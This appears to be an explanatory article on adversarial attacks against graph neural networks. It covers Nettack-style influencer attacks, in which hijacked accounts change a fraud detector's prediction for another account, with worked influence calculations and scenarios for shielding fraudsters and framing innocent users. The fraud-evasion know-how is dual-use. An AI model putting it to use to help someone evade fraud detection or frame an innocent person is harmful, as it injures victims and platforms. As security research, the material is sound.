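# Targets and attackers in graph-based learning: attacking one node to mislead the prediction for another

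## Why a prediction about one node depends on others

Graph-based learning is machine learning that makes predictions about items, called nodes, from the links between them and from each node's own attributes. Researchers use it to sort scientific papers by topic and to work out the roles of proteins, and companies use it to find abusive accounts on social networks. Because the models draw on a node's neighbours, somebody who controls a few nodes can change the prediction for a node they do not control. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) describes this kind of attack. The target is the node whose prediction the adversary wants to change, and the attackers are the nodes the adversary can alter. The target need not be one of the attackers. For example, a fraudster could hijack some accounts and manipulate them so that a model misjudges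 an account the fraudster does not control.

### A payment network as a graph

A payment company holds records on N accounts and wants to classify each one as fraudulent or honest. A graph can represent these records, with a node for each account and an edge between any two accounts that have exchanged money. The adjacency matrix A is an N × N table with a 1 in row u, column v if accounts u and v share an edge, and a 0 otherwise. A second table, the feature matrix X, has one row per account and lists attributes such as the account's age, number of failed log-ins and typical payment size. Investigators have already labelled a few accounts as fraudulent or honest. Node classification is the task of predicting the remaining labels from A, X and the known labels.

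The payments help because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2016) names it as the assumption behind graph-based learning from few labels. If three of an account's four regular partners are known frauds, the account is worth checking even when its own record is clean. The assumption can fail when fraudsters deal mostly with their victims, because their neighbours are then honest. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) finds that links between unlike nodes (heterophily) weaken models that rely on homophily in almost all of the twelve fields it surveys.

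### What one layer computes

A graph neural network (GNN) computes a representation of each node, which is a list of numbers, by repeatedly combining it with the representations of the node's neighbours. The standard version is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. One layer of it is

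$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,(A + I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

Each row of $H^{(l)}$ is one node's representation after l layers, and $H^{(0)}$ is X. All nodes share the weight matrix $W^{(l)}$, which is learned during training. The function σ is applied to each number separately and is usually the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

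The normalised adjacency matrix $\hat{A}$ is the only part specific to graphs. Adding the identity matrix I to A gives every node an edge to itself, so that its own features count along with those of its neighbours. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ contains the degree $d_i$ of each node i, which is its number of edges, including the self-edge. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows, where the weight between nodes i and j is $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. People usually call this averaging, though the weights need not add up to one.

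An account with three partners has degree 4, counting itself. Its own features enter the sum with weight 1/√(4 × 4) = 0.25. A partner that trades with nobody else has degree 2, so its features have weight 1/√(4 × 2) ≈ 0.35, which is more than the account's own. A partner shop that trades with 99 accounts has degree 100, so its features have weight 1/√(4 × 100) = 0.05.

For node classification Kipf and Welling stack two layers:

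$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right).$$

The softmax turns each node's final scores into probabilities, one per class. Training adjusts the two weight matrices to make the correct class more probable at the labelled nodes. Unlabelled nodes also affect training, because their features contribute to the representations of nearby labelled nodes.

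After the first layer, an account's row contains information from its direct partners. By the second layer, those partners' rows contain information from their own partners, so the account's score depends on accounts two payments away. Chen, Zhu and Song (2017), in *Stochastic Training of Graph Convolutional Networks with Variance Reduction*, define a node's receptive field as the set of nodes that its prediction draws on, which with L layers is all those within L steps. Replacing $\hat{A}$ with the identity matrix turns the GCN into an ordinary neural network whose receptive field is the node alone. The field grows quickly with depth. In a Reddit graph of 232,965 nodes, Chen and colleagues count an average of 10,858 neighbours at two steps, nearly 5% of the graph.

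### The citation graphs

Most experiments on these attacks use public citation graphs rather than payment networks. The nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the features record which words each paper contains. According to *Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs Based on Local Label Distributions* (2018), Cora contains machine-learning papers in seven categories, CiteSeer contains computer-science papers in six, and PubMed contains papers on diabetes in three. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per class and tested on 1,000 others. For comparison, they also trained a network that ignored the citations. The table combines their figures with Chen and colleagues' neighbour counts.

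| Graph | Papers | Citation links | Classes | Average neighbours at two steps | GCN accuracy | Accuracy without the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 37 | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 15 | 70.3% | 46.5% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 60 | 79.0% | 71.4% |

The difference between the last two columns roughly measures how much accuracy comes from the neighbours. It is about 26 percentage points on Cora, 24 on CiteSeer and under 8 on PubMed.

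Misclassification here means assigning a paper to the wrong topic, such as putting a paper on probabilistic models under neural networks, and nobody profits from that. The experiments test whether an adversary could change a prediction, but they provide no evidence about motive or cost. The citation graphs are still a fair stand-in for the payment network because Kipf and Welling treat citations as undirected. When a new paper cites an old one, the old paper gains a neighbour even though its authors did nothing.

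Studies use different versions of the graphs. Zügner and colleagues kept only the largest connected part of each graph, which left 2,110 papers in CiteSeer, and they used a related graph, Cora-ML, with 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges. Accuracies for "Cora" and "Cora-ML" therefore come from different tests. A typical neighbourhood is small in all of these graphs. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) gives an average degree of 5.68 for Cora-ML, so an adversary who can change half a dozen edges at one paper can replace most of its neighbourhood.

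### Independent items and linked nodes

Suppose the payment company ignored the payments and scored each account only from its own features. The prediction for account v would be $f_\theta(x_v)$, where $x_v$ is the account's row of X and θ denotes the trained weights. With θ fixed, an adversary could change v's score only by changing $x_v$. A GNN's prediction, $f_\theta(A, X)_v$, depends on the features of every node in the receptive field and the edges among them, so an adversary can also change it by editing a partner's profile or by sending money from a partner's account to somebody new.

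Security researchers classify attacks by when they happen. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which an evasion attack modifies the samples given to an already trained model, while a poisoning attack inserts or modifies training samples. This definition of evasion fits independent items best, because the modified sample is then also the one the model gets wrong, whereas on a graph the two can be different nodes.

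Indirect influence in general was known before 2018. Poisoning changes θ, and every prediction depends on θ, as Zügner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) measured how strong the effect can be. The experiment used a network trained on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish, which classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, the researchers looked for a change to one training image, too small to see, that would flip the prediction for the test image after they retrained the network's top layer. They found one in 335 cases (57%). Changing two training images worked in 77% of cases, and changing ten worked in all but one.

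Shafahi and Huang (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, added new, correctly labelled images to the training set instead of altering existing ones. One added image could control the prediction for a chosen test image when the developer adapted a ready-made network. When the developer trained all of the network's layers, the attack needed about 50 added images to be reliable.

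Both attacks require access to the training data and somebody to train the model afterwards. In a graph, an attacker can change an account's score without changing the weights, because the model uses the altered partner directly when it calculates that score. Poisoning is still possible, and it can shift the target's score even when the altered account is outside the target's receptive field, because training on that account can change the weights.

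### When the test nodes are present during training

Evasion and poisoning are clearly distinct only when training data and test data are separate, and in node classification they often are not. Yang and colleagues distinguish transductive learning, in which the model labels only items already present at training time, from inductive learning, in which it handles items that appear later. A payment company works transductively if it retrains its model every night on its whole network and then scores the accounts in that network. If an adversary edits an account during the day, the company uses the edited account that night for both training and prediction, so the same edit is both poisoning and evasion. For this reason, Zügner and colleagues consider attacks on a model with fixed weights unrealistic in the transductive setting, and their main tests retrain the model on the altered graph.

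Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer trains the model on deliberately attacked graphs. Work on this defence reused the transductive benchmarks to test models without retraining them. The experimenter trains a model on Cora with the test papers present, alters the graph, and runs the same model again. Gosch and colleagues point out that this is, strictly speaking, an inductive test in which only the adversary changes the graph. A developer can pass it trivially by storing the clean graph during training and substituting it for any later graph. The predictions then never change, so every attack fails with no loss of accuracy on the clean graph.

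Trained models can come close to this without any such device. Gosch and colleagues trained a flexible GNN called GPRGNN on heavily attacked versions of Cora. For the test papers, they used provisional labels that an earlier model had derived from the clean graph. GPRGNN's accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attack because it had memorised which features went with which label.

A stored graph would be useless to the payment company, because new accounts and genuine payments arrive every day. Holding the test nodes back during training keeps a model from relying on one. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) does this by training the model on only the training nodes and the edges among them, then giving it the whole graph at test time. *EvA* (2025), a study of attacks on graphs, reports transductive results, where the test nodes are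 present during training, only as a supplement, because a model can look robust just by memorising the clean graph. An attack that succeeds in this setting is still a success, but a high robustness score for a fixed model trained this way is weak evidence that the defence works.

### The two expectations of 2018

When Zügner and colleagues began their work, it was unclear whether dependence on neighbours would make a model harder or easier to mislead. They reasoned that a prediction based on several nodes jointly might be more robust than one based on a single item, but that information might also spread along the edges, so that manipulating one node would affect many others.

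The hope of robustness had some basis. *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification* (Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath, 2021) later quantified the benefit of averaging for an idealised graph with two classes, whose features scatter randomly around two centres. Averaging over neighbours shrinks the scatter by a factor of about √D, where D is the expected degree. A straight boundary can then separate classes whose centres are closer together by roughly the same factor. With 100 neighbours, the centres can be a tenth as far apart. But averaging also multiplies the distance between the centres by (p − q)/(p + q), where p is the probability of an edge within a class and q the probability of one between classes. Using the graph therefore makes classification worse if the edges are noisy enough and the features already separate the classes clearly.

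Facebook has used a related idea. Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Entity Classification*, describe a detector that judges each account by more than 20,000 features drawn from its direct and indirect neighbours, though it is not a GNN. They argue that a fraudster can easily control how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many all of its friends send. They estimate that the system reduced abusive accounts by about 27% beyond what other methods had caught.

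Neither argument applies when an adversary controls some of the neighbours. Random errors cancel in an average because they point in unrelated directions, but an adversary can push several accounts the same way. The friends' behaviour is outside the fraudster's control only when the friends are strangers, so Xu and colleagues treat groups of abusive accounts that link to one another as a separate case. The size of receptive fields supports the fear that damage can spread. In the Reddit graph, an average node is within two steps of more than 10,000 others. An adversary who takes over such a node alters an input to a two-layer GCN's predictions for all of them, though how much each prediction changes depends on the weights along the connecting paths.

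## Targets, attackers and the influencer attack

An adversary seldom has access to a whole network, and may not have access to the account whose classification they want to change. Zügner and colleagues therefore specify in their attack model which prediction the adversary wants to change, which nodes they can alter and how many changes they can make.

### The attack model

The adversary starts with a graph $G^{(0)} = (A^{(0)}, X^{(0)})$, made up of an adjacency matrix and a feature matrix, and turns it into an altered graph $G' = (A', X')$. Changes to the features are a feature attack, changes to the edges are a structure attack, and one attack can combine both. The target is a single node $v_0$, and the attacker nodes form a set $\mathcal{A}$, written with a curly letter to distinguish it from the adjacency matrix. Every change has to touch an attacker node:

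$$X'_{ui} \neq X^{(0)}_{ui} \Rightarrow u \in \mathcal{A}, \qquad A'_{uv} \neq A^{(0)}_{uv} \Rightarrow u \in \mathcal{A} \ \text{or}\ v \in \mathcal{A}.$$

The adversary can change a feature of node u only if u is an attacker node, and can add or delete an edge only if at least one end is an attacker node. In the payment network, an adversary who has hijacked an account can rewrite its profile and send money from it to anybody, but cannot alter payments between two other accounts. This rules out most changes. The 2,810 papers in Cora-ML form 3,946,645 pairs, each of which could gain or lose an edge. With five attacker nodes, the adversary can alter only the 14,035 pairs that include at least one of them, about one in 280.

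A budget Δ limits the total number of changes:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} \left|X^{(0)}_{ui} - X'_{ui}\right| + \sum_{u<v} \left|A^{(0)}_{uv} - A'_{uv}\right| \leq \Delta.$$

The features in this model are binary, such as whether a paper contains a certain word, so each term is 0 or 1 and the sum counts the changes. The condition u < v makes each edge count once. With Δ = 3, an adversary could insert two words and add one edge, either all at one attacker node or spread over several. A payment company would need a different formula, because features such as typical payment size are not binary, and changing one by a few dollars could use up the whole budget. The budget is separate from the number of attacker nodes. One fraudster might make hundreds of payments from each of two hijacked accounts, while another might use hundreds of accounts once each.

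By default, the adversary can see the whole graph, including the parts they cannot alter. Zügner and colleagues chose this as a worst case. Among all the graphs that satisfy the two conditions, the adversary looks for the one that maximises

$$\ln \frac{\max_{c \neq c_{old}} Z^*_{v_0,c}}{Z^*_{v_0,c_{old}}},$$

where $c_{old}$ is the target's class in the original graph and $Z^*_{v_0,c}$ is the probability that the model gives to class c for the target after the attack. Suppose the model originally rates an account as 80% likely to be fraudulent and 20% likely to be honest. The objective is then ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39. If an attack shifts the probabilities to 40% and 60%, the objective rises to ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. A positive value means that some other class has overtaken $c_{old}$.

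Zügner and colleagues report their results as a classification margin, which is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable other class. A negative margin means the model misclassifies the node. In the example, the margin falls from 0.6 to −0.2.

The experimenter can set $c_{old}$ to the target's true class or to the class that the model originally predicted. The choice matters for nodes that the model misclassifies. Suppose the model classifies a fraudulent account as honest. If $c_{old}$ is the true class, the attack counts as successful before the adversary does anything. If $c_{old}$ is the predicted class, the attack counts as successful when the adversary corrects the model's mistake.

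The star on $Z^*$ means that the developer retrains the model on the altered graph before it classifies the target. This makes the search slow, because finding the exact effect of any candidate change takes a full training run. An evasion attack is a simpler variant in which the weights stay fixed. Zügner and colleagues also add conditions to keep the changes unnoticeable, such as preserving the graph's degree distribution.

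### Direct and influencer attacks

Zügner and colleagues call an attack direct if the target is the only attacker node ($\mathcal{A} = \{v_0\}$) and an influencer attack if the target is not an attacker node ($v_0 \notin \mathcal{A}$). Other papers call an influencer attack an indirect or influence attack.

Zügner and colleagues gave everyday examples in their 2018 conference talk. In a direct attack, the owner of a website changes its content, or a user unfollows accounts that the model rates as untrustworthy. In an influencer attack, the adversary hijacks the accounts of the target's friends or builds a link farm, which is a group of pages created to link to other pages.

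In the 2018 influencer tests, the attackers were five randomly chosen neighbours of the target, so the results don't show how well the attack works from more distant nodes.

### Two meanings of "targeted"

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses "targeted" to refer to either nodes or labels. When a model classifies nodes, an attack is targeted if the adversary wants to change the predictions for a small set of chosen nodes. When a model classifies whole graphs, an attack is targeted if the adversary wants the model to assign a specific label.

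The attack by Zügner and colleagues targets a specific node but doesn't aim for a specific wrong label, because the maximum over c in the objective selects whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. Suppose a model rates a paper as 50% likely to be about neural networks, 30% theory and 20% probabilistic models. An adversary who will accept any error only has to raise theory above neural networks, while one who wants the label "probabilistic models" has to raise that class above both of the others, which is usually harder. In fraud detection with two classes, this difference disappears because the only wrong label for a fraudulent account is "honest".

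An adversary may also want to lower a model's overall accuracy on the test nodes, without caring which ones the model gets wrong. Jin and colleagues call this an untargeted attack. Evidence about one kind of attack does not transfer easily to the other. An adversary who lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 70% could not necessarily have chosen which predictions would change. Conversely, suppose an experimenter attacks 40 nodes one at a time and misleads the model about every one. Each attack has its own budget and its own altered graph, so the result does not show that one adversary could change all 40 predictions at once.

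### Where the definition is unclear

A fraudster opens six accounts and wants one of them to pass as honest. The 2018 definition has no name for this attack, though it must be common. It is not an influencer attack, because the target is an attacker node, and it is not a direct attack, because the other five accounts are attacker nodes too. Adding a node to $\mathcal{A}$ can only add to the changes the adversary can make, so for the same budget, the best possible attack with all six accounts is at least as strong as the best one with the target alone or with the other five. A defence that withstands direct attacks and influencer attacks separately could still fail when the two are combined.

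Edges between an attacker node and the target are harder to classify. Suppose a hijacked account sends money to the target. The rule permits the new edge because one end is an attacker node, and the attack counts as an influencer attack because the target is not an attacker node. But Zügner and colleagues describe an influencer attack as one in which nobody manipulates the target directly, and the payment changes the target's own neighbourhood. If the target had three partners, its degree rises from 4 to 5, counting the self-edge. The weight of its own features in the GCN's sum then falls from 0.25 to 0.20, and the weights of its old partners fall too.

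Researchers have classified such edges differently. Jin and colleagues define a direct attack as one that modifies the target's features or edges, so the payment counts as a direct attack. In their 2018 talk, Zügner and colleagues also classed adding connections to the target as a direct attack, and gave buying followers as an example. But the seller controls the followers' accounts and need not control the buyer's, so under the written rule the seller carries out an influencer attack.

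Under the written rule, influencer and direct attacks differ little when there are many attackers. If every node except the target is an attacker node, every edge in the graph has at least one end in $\mathcal{A}$. An influencer attack can then make any change to the target's edges that a direct attack could, but it still cannot change the target's features.

GreatX, a library of attacks on graph models, uses a narrower rule in its version of Nettack, the algorithm that Zügner and colleagues designed to search for good attacks. In influencer mode, the code considers adding or deleting edges between an attacker node and any other node except the target. It uses five attackers by default and takes them from the target's neighbours first. If the target has fewer than five neighbours, it picks the rest from elsewhere in the graph.

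| Situation | Zügner and colleagues' written rule | Jin and colleagues' survey | GreatX code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adversary edits only the target | Direct | Direct | Direct mode |
| The adversary edits a neighbour's features | Influencer | Influencer | Influencer mode |
| A hijacked account adds an edge to the target | Influencer | Direct | Excluded from influencer mode |
| The adversary edits the target and other nodes | No name | Direct | No such mode |

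With five attackers in Cora-ML, the narrower rule removes only 5 of the 14,035 pairs that the adversary could alter, but those 5 are the ones that change the target's own neighbourhood. Excluding them is useful for research, because any remaining effect must come from changes elsewhere in the graph, but it is less useful for estimating risk. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016), a study of fake followers and reviews, assumes that a fraudulent account can trivially add an edge to any other node. Anybody can follow a public account or send it money without asking. In those networks, influencer tests that exclude edges to the target probably understate what an adversary could do with the same accounts. The exclusion is more realistic where the target has to accept a connection, as with friend requests.

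Jin and colleagues describe an attack that only adds or removes edges between a target and a small set of "bad actor" nodes. The same set can be used to mislead a model about any target. Their example is Wikipedia's hoax articles, which have few links to real articles. An adversary could make a model put real articles in the wrong category by adding or removing links between them and the hoaxes.

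An adversary may also own the target but avoid editing it, perhaps because the company is already reviewing the account and would notice a sudden change. An experimenter can treat this case as an influencer attack by leaving the target out of $\mathcal{A}$, because the formulas restrict only the changes and do not depend on who owns the target. If the fraudster alters only their other accounts, an outsider who had hijacked those accounts could produce the same graph and so the same prediction. The owner also knows the target's features and can see whether its payments still go through. This gives no advantage in the default model, where the adversary already sees the whole graph, but it could matter when the adversary has limited knowledge.

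### Shielding the guilty and framing the innocent

An adversary might want a fraudulent account to pass as honest (shielding) or an honest account to look fraudulent (framing). The objective differs only in $c_{old}$, which is "fraudulent" for shielding and "honest" for framing. The hijacked accounts example in the 2018 paper fits either aim. Jin and colleagues give an example of shielding, in which fraudsters fake connections with customers who have high credit scores to get past a fraud detector.

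In shielding, the fraudster or an accomplice usually owns the target and can edit it directly, so an influencer attack is an extra option. In framing, the target belongs to the victim, so the adversary has to work through other accounts unless they can hijack the victim's. The high success rates of direct attacks are therefore relevant mainly to shielding. For framing, the relevant results are those for influencer attacks, including attacks that add edges to the target.

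Shielding and framing harm different people. When shielding succeeds, the fraudster keeps a working account and its victims lose money, some of which the company may have to refund. An innocent customer who is framed may lose access to their money during the investigation, and the company pays for an investigation that finds no fraud. Framing alone brings the adversary no stolen money, so they need another motive, such as harming a competitor, extorting the account's owner or overloading the investigators with false alarms.

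If the model relies on homophily, the adversary also needs different neighbours for each attack. Shielding requires neighbours that look honest, which are hard to get, while framing requires neighbours that look fraudulent. An account the company already suspects is useless for shielding, but it could still frame an innocent account by sending it money.

Adjusting the detector to resist one aim can make the other easier. Suppose the company flags an account when the model's fraud probability exceeds 50%, and then raises the threshold to 90% to protect honest customers. An adversary who wants to frame an account rated at 10% has to raise its probability by 80 percentage points instead of 40. But an adversary who wants to shield an account rated at 95% only has to lower its probability by 5 points instead of 45.

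Fake accounts can already be used to harm as well as to promote. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Algorithm Detects Online Fraudsters*, they post both flattering and unflattering reviews. An unflattering review lowers a business's rating but doesn't frame it, because it doesn't make the business look fraudulent. A flattering review might frame the business if a rival paid for it. Hooi and colleagues assume that accounts that receive links from fraudsters are the fraudsters' paying customers. Somebody who bought fake followers for a rival would make the rival look like a customer, and a detector built on that assumption could flag the rival.

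### Earlier versions in web spam and fraud detection

Web spammers were using some pages to change the score of another long before graph neural networks existed. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's *Web Spam Taxonomy* divides web pages into three groups by how much a spammer can change them. The spammer fully controls their own pages, which include a target page they want search engines to rank highly. They can make small changes to accessible pages, for example by posting a comment with a link on somebody's blog. They cannot modify inaccessible pages. The spammer has separate budgets for the number of own pages and the number of accessible pages.

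Most of the spammer's changes are new links, but some resemble a feature attack on a neighbour. Search engines use a link's clickable text to assess both the page containing the link and the page it leads to. A spammer can therefore make the target look relevant to a search by putting words in the links to it from other pages.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, calculate how much a spammer can gain. They study PageRank, an algorithm that scores a page by the number and importance of the pages linking to it. It models a person who follows a random link with probability c and otherwise jumps to a random page. A spammer with k boosting pages gets the highest score for the target by making all of them link to it and to nothing else, and by making the target link back to at least one of them. Without any links from outside, the target's score is

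$$p_0 = \frac{ck + 1}{(1 + c)\,N},$$

where N is the number of pages on the web. With the common value c = 0.85, 100 boosting pages give the target a score of about 46/N, and 1,000 give it about 460/N. The average score is at most 1/N.

The spammer can raise the score further with hijacked links, which come from pages outside the farm, such as web directories and unmoderated message boards. These pages are the closest match to hijacked accounts, but the spammer has much less control over them. A spammer who posts a link on a message board cannot rewrite the board or remove its other links, whereas the 2018 model lets the adversary change any feature or edge of an attacker node. The spammer owns the target page and edits its links to get the best result. In the 2018 model, a spam farm is the unnamed case in which the adversary controls the target and other nodes.

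FRAUDAR discusses hijacked accounts two years before Zügner and colleagues used them as an example, but for a different purpose. In FRAUDAR, fraudsters use accounts they control to add followers or reviews for paying customers. To avoid detection, they also link these accounts to honest users or products, which Hooi and colleagues call camouflage. A hijacked account comes with realistic camouflage, because its real owner's normal follows and reviews help hide it. In the 2018 example, the fraudster alters hijacked accounts to change the prediction for a different account.

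FRAUDAR looks for groups of users and customers with unusually many links between them. In its simplest form, it scores a group by dividing the number of links inside it by the number of nodes. Camouflage links lead out of the group, so adding them cannot lower this score. A GCN lacks this protection because every new edge raises a node's degree and reduces the weight of its existing neighbours.

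The closest precursor in machine learning is a defence for models that label linked items jointly, so that the label of one item can affect the labels of others. In *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, Torkamani and Lowd (2013) assume an adversary that can change up to a fixed number of binary features, and their training method finds the weights that perform best against the worst such changes. Torkamani (2013) explains that earlier adversarial methods assumed independent items. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) still listed this work among only a few adversarial studies of graph data.

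Torkamani and Lowd's adversary has a budget but no set of attacker nodes. As Zügner and colleagues point out, it can change the features of every item. To change the label of one account, it could edit that account directly instead of going through its neighbours.

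## How a change at one node reaches another

An influencer attack works only if a change at an attacker node alters the model's scores for the target. The size of the effect depends on the routes between the two nodes and on the model's weights. In a GCN without the ReLU, the routes and the weights contribute separate factors, both small enough to calculate by hand.

### The influence formula

The ReLU makes exact calculation difficult, because it passes a number on or replaces it with zero depending on all the inputs. Zügner and colleagues leave it out when they plan attacks. Each layer then multiplies by $\hat{A}$ on the left and by a weight matrix on the right, so a model with L layers computes the scores

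$$S = \hat{A}^L X W, \qquad W = W^{(0)} W^{(1)} \cdots W^{(L-1)}.$$

Row v of S holds node v's scores, one per class, before the softmax. Suppose the adversary adds a row of changes d to the features of node u. For binary features, d contains a 1 for each word inserted, a −1 for each word deleted and zeros elsewhere. If the edges and weights stay the same, the target's scores change by

$$\Delta S_v = [\hat{A}^L]_{vu} \cdot d \cdot W.$$

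The influence of u on v is $[\hat{A}^L]_{vu}$, which depends only on the graph. The product dW has one number per class and depends only on the change and the model, so it is the same whichever node the adversary edits.

In the 2018 attack model, the adversary maximises the difference between two classes' scores, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The adversary can therefore choose words and nodes mostly separately, picking the words whose weights differ most between the two classes and the node with the most influence. The choices are not fully independent, because the adversary cannot add a word to a paper that already contains it.

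To calculate the influence of u on v, list every walk of L steps from v to u, counting a self-edge as a step that stays in place. Multiply the edge weights $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ along each walk and add up the products. For two layers and two nodes that share an edge, this gives

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{vu} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v d_u}}\left(\frac{1}{d_v} + \frac{1}{d_u} + \sum_{k} \frac{1}{d_k}\right),$$

where k runs over the neighbours that v and u have in common. For two nodes two steps apart, only the sum over k remains.

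### A four-node example

Four accounts form a chain, c–a–t–b, with t as the target. Counting self-edges, t and a have degree 3, while b and c have degree 2. In a two-layer model, two paths lead from t to b. One stays at t and then moves to b, which contributes 1/3 × 0.408 = 0.136. The other moves to b and then stays there, which contributes 0.408 × 1/2 = 0.204. The influence of b on t is the sum, 0.340.

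Suppose t's correct class leads by 0.3 in raw scores, which with two classes means probabilities of about 57% and 43%. Suppose also that each feature flip reduces this lead by the influence of the node whose feature is flipped.

| Node | Degree | Influence on t | Flips needed | Influence after adding the edge c–t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 3 | 0.389 | 1 | 0.354 |
| b | 2 | 0.340 | 1 | 0.265 |
| a | 3 | 0.222 | 2 | 0.265 |
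| c | 2 | 0.136 | 3 | 0.265 |

Accounts a and b both trade directly with t, but b has more influence on t because it trades with nobody else. After the first layer, b's own features have a weight of 1/2 in its row, compared with 1/3 for a, whose row also includes c. The edge from b to t also has a larger weight than the edge from a to t (0.408 compared with 0.333).

The differences are much larger in a network with hubs. The target again has three partners, and one of them is a shop that trades with 99 accounts. A partner that trades only with the target has an influence of 0.265, while the shop has 0.013. Another customer of the shop, with no other partners, has 0.0035. With the same margin of 0.3, the adversary needs 2 flips at the small partner, 24 at the shop or 85 at the other customer. All of these accounts are in the target's receptive field, so the size of the field greatly overstates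 how many accounts are useful to an adversary.

Effects from several attacker nodes add up. In the chain, one flip at a and one at c together reduce the margin by 0.358, which is more than the margin of 0.3, so the model misclassifies the target. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, state this as a threshold rule for an adversary who makes the same change at every attacker node. The model misclassifies a node when the attackers' total influence exceeds the node's margin divided by the effect of the change. The threshold in the example is 0.3/1 = 0.3, and a change with twice the effect would halve it. If the change favours the correct class, no amount of influence will cause a misclassification.

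### Adding an edge

Now suppose c sends money to t. The new edge raises c's influence from 0.136 to 0.265, because c can now reach t directly as well as through a. It also raises a's influence, because a gains a second route through c. b's influence falls from 0.340 to 0.265, because t now has more partners.

A new edge also changes the margin before the adversary edits any features. Suppose the features of t, a and b each favour the correct class by 0.46, and those of c favour the wrong class by 1. The original margin is 0.46 × 0.951 − 0.136 ≈ 0.30, where 0.951 is the combined influence of t, a and b. The new edge reduces it to 0.46 × 0.884 − 0.265 ≈ 0.14. One flip at c is then enough to mislead the model, so the adversary needs two changes, an edge and a flip, instead of three flips.

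The influence formula does not cover a change to an edge, because such a change alters a whole row of $\hat{A}^L$ at once. For two layers, Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry of $\hat{A}^2$ from the degrees and edges involved, without multiplying the matrices again.

### Nodes that are too far away

If u is more than L steps from v, no walk of L steps joins them, so u's influence is exactly zero, even with the ReLU. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any GNN in which each message depends only on the two nodes it connects and on local information about their edge, and in which each node updates its representation separately. In a one-layer model, an adversary could rewrite every feature of c without changing t's scores. With two layers, c has some influence, and attacks from two steps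 away have misled GCNs in experiments.

This limit assumes that the edges and the model's weights are fixed. Retraining on altered data can remove it, and so can a new edge, since a hijacked account six payments away from the target can pay the target and become its neighbour. An adversary can even have a small effect from outside the receptive field, because a GCN weights neighbours by degree, and a node's degree counts all its neighbours, including those outside the field. Suppose that a fifth account, e, pays c in the original chain. It is then three steps from t, so a two-layer model does not use its features when it scores t. But the payment raises c's degree from 2 to 3, which lowers c's influence on t from 0.136 to 0.111.

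Some models are designed without such a limit. Graph transformers let every node draw on every other. *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks* (Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues, 2023) describes this as replacing the graph with one where every pair of nodes shares an edge. Other models add a virtual node with an edge to every real node, so all nodes are at most two steps apart. According to *Spatio-Spectral Graph Neural Networks* (2024), a model with a virtual node or a global filter can keep its sensitivity above a fixed level at any distance, whereas ordinary message passing can lose sensitivity exponentially with distance. Even so, a distant account is not always a useful attacker. Navuluru and colleagues point out that a standard virtual node gives all nodes the same importance, so each of a million accounts contributes very little.

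Data preparation can have the same effect. Navuluru and colleagues give the example of an edge attribute calculated from the features of all nodes. If a payment company divides every payment by the average payment on its network, an adversary who makes very large payments anywhere on the network changes the inputs for every account.

### What the linear formula leaves out

In the linear model, a given change always shifts the scores by the same amount, but with the ReLU, the shift depends on the other features. A hidden unit that outputs zero may block the change, while a change that switches a unit on may have a large effect.

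The linear model does not give an upper limit on the damage either. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) states that the strongest feature attack on the linear model bounds the strongest one on the real GCN, but this fails when weights cancel. Suppose one feature x feeds two hidden units with weights 1 and −1, and the model adds their outputs. Without the ReLU, the result is x − x = 0 for any x. With the ReLU, the result is |x|, so changing x from 0 to 1 changes the GCN's output but not the linear model's.

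Di Giovanni and colleagues prove a limit that does allow for the ReLU. For a GCN, it has the form

$$\left\| \frac{\partial h_v^{(L)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}} \right\| \leq (c_\sigma\, w\, p)^L \, [\hat{A}^L]_{vu}.$$

The left side measures how quickly the target's final representation changes as the attacker's features change. On the right, $c_\sigma$ is the steepest slope of the nonlinear function (1 for the ReLU), w is the largest weight and p is the number of units per layer. With two layers of 16 units and a largest weight of 0.5, the first factor is (0.5 × 16)² = 64, so the upper limit is loose. But the graph factor is the same as in the linear formula, which gives some reason to rank attacker nodes by that factor.

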